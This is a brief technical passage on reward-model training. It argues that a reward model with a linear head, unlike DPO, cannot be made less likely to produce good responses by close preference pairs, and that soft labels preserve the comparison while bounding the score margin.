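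A separate reward model with a linear head doesn't write responses, so training on close pairs can't make it less likely to produce good ones. Some of the damage that researchers see in DPO should therefore not occur. But imitation can't replace comparison, because a reward model has to tell the two responses apart. A soft label is a more natural way to keep a close pair, since it preserves the comparison and limits how large the margin between the two scores can grow.
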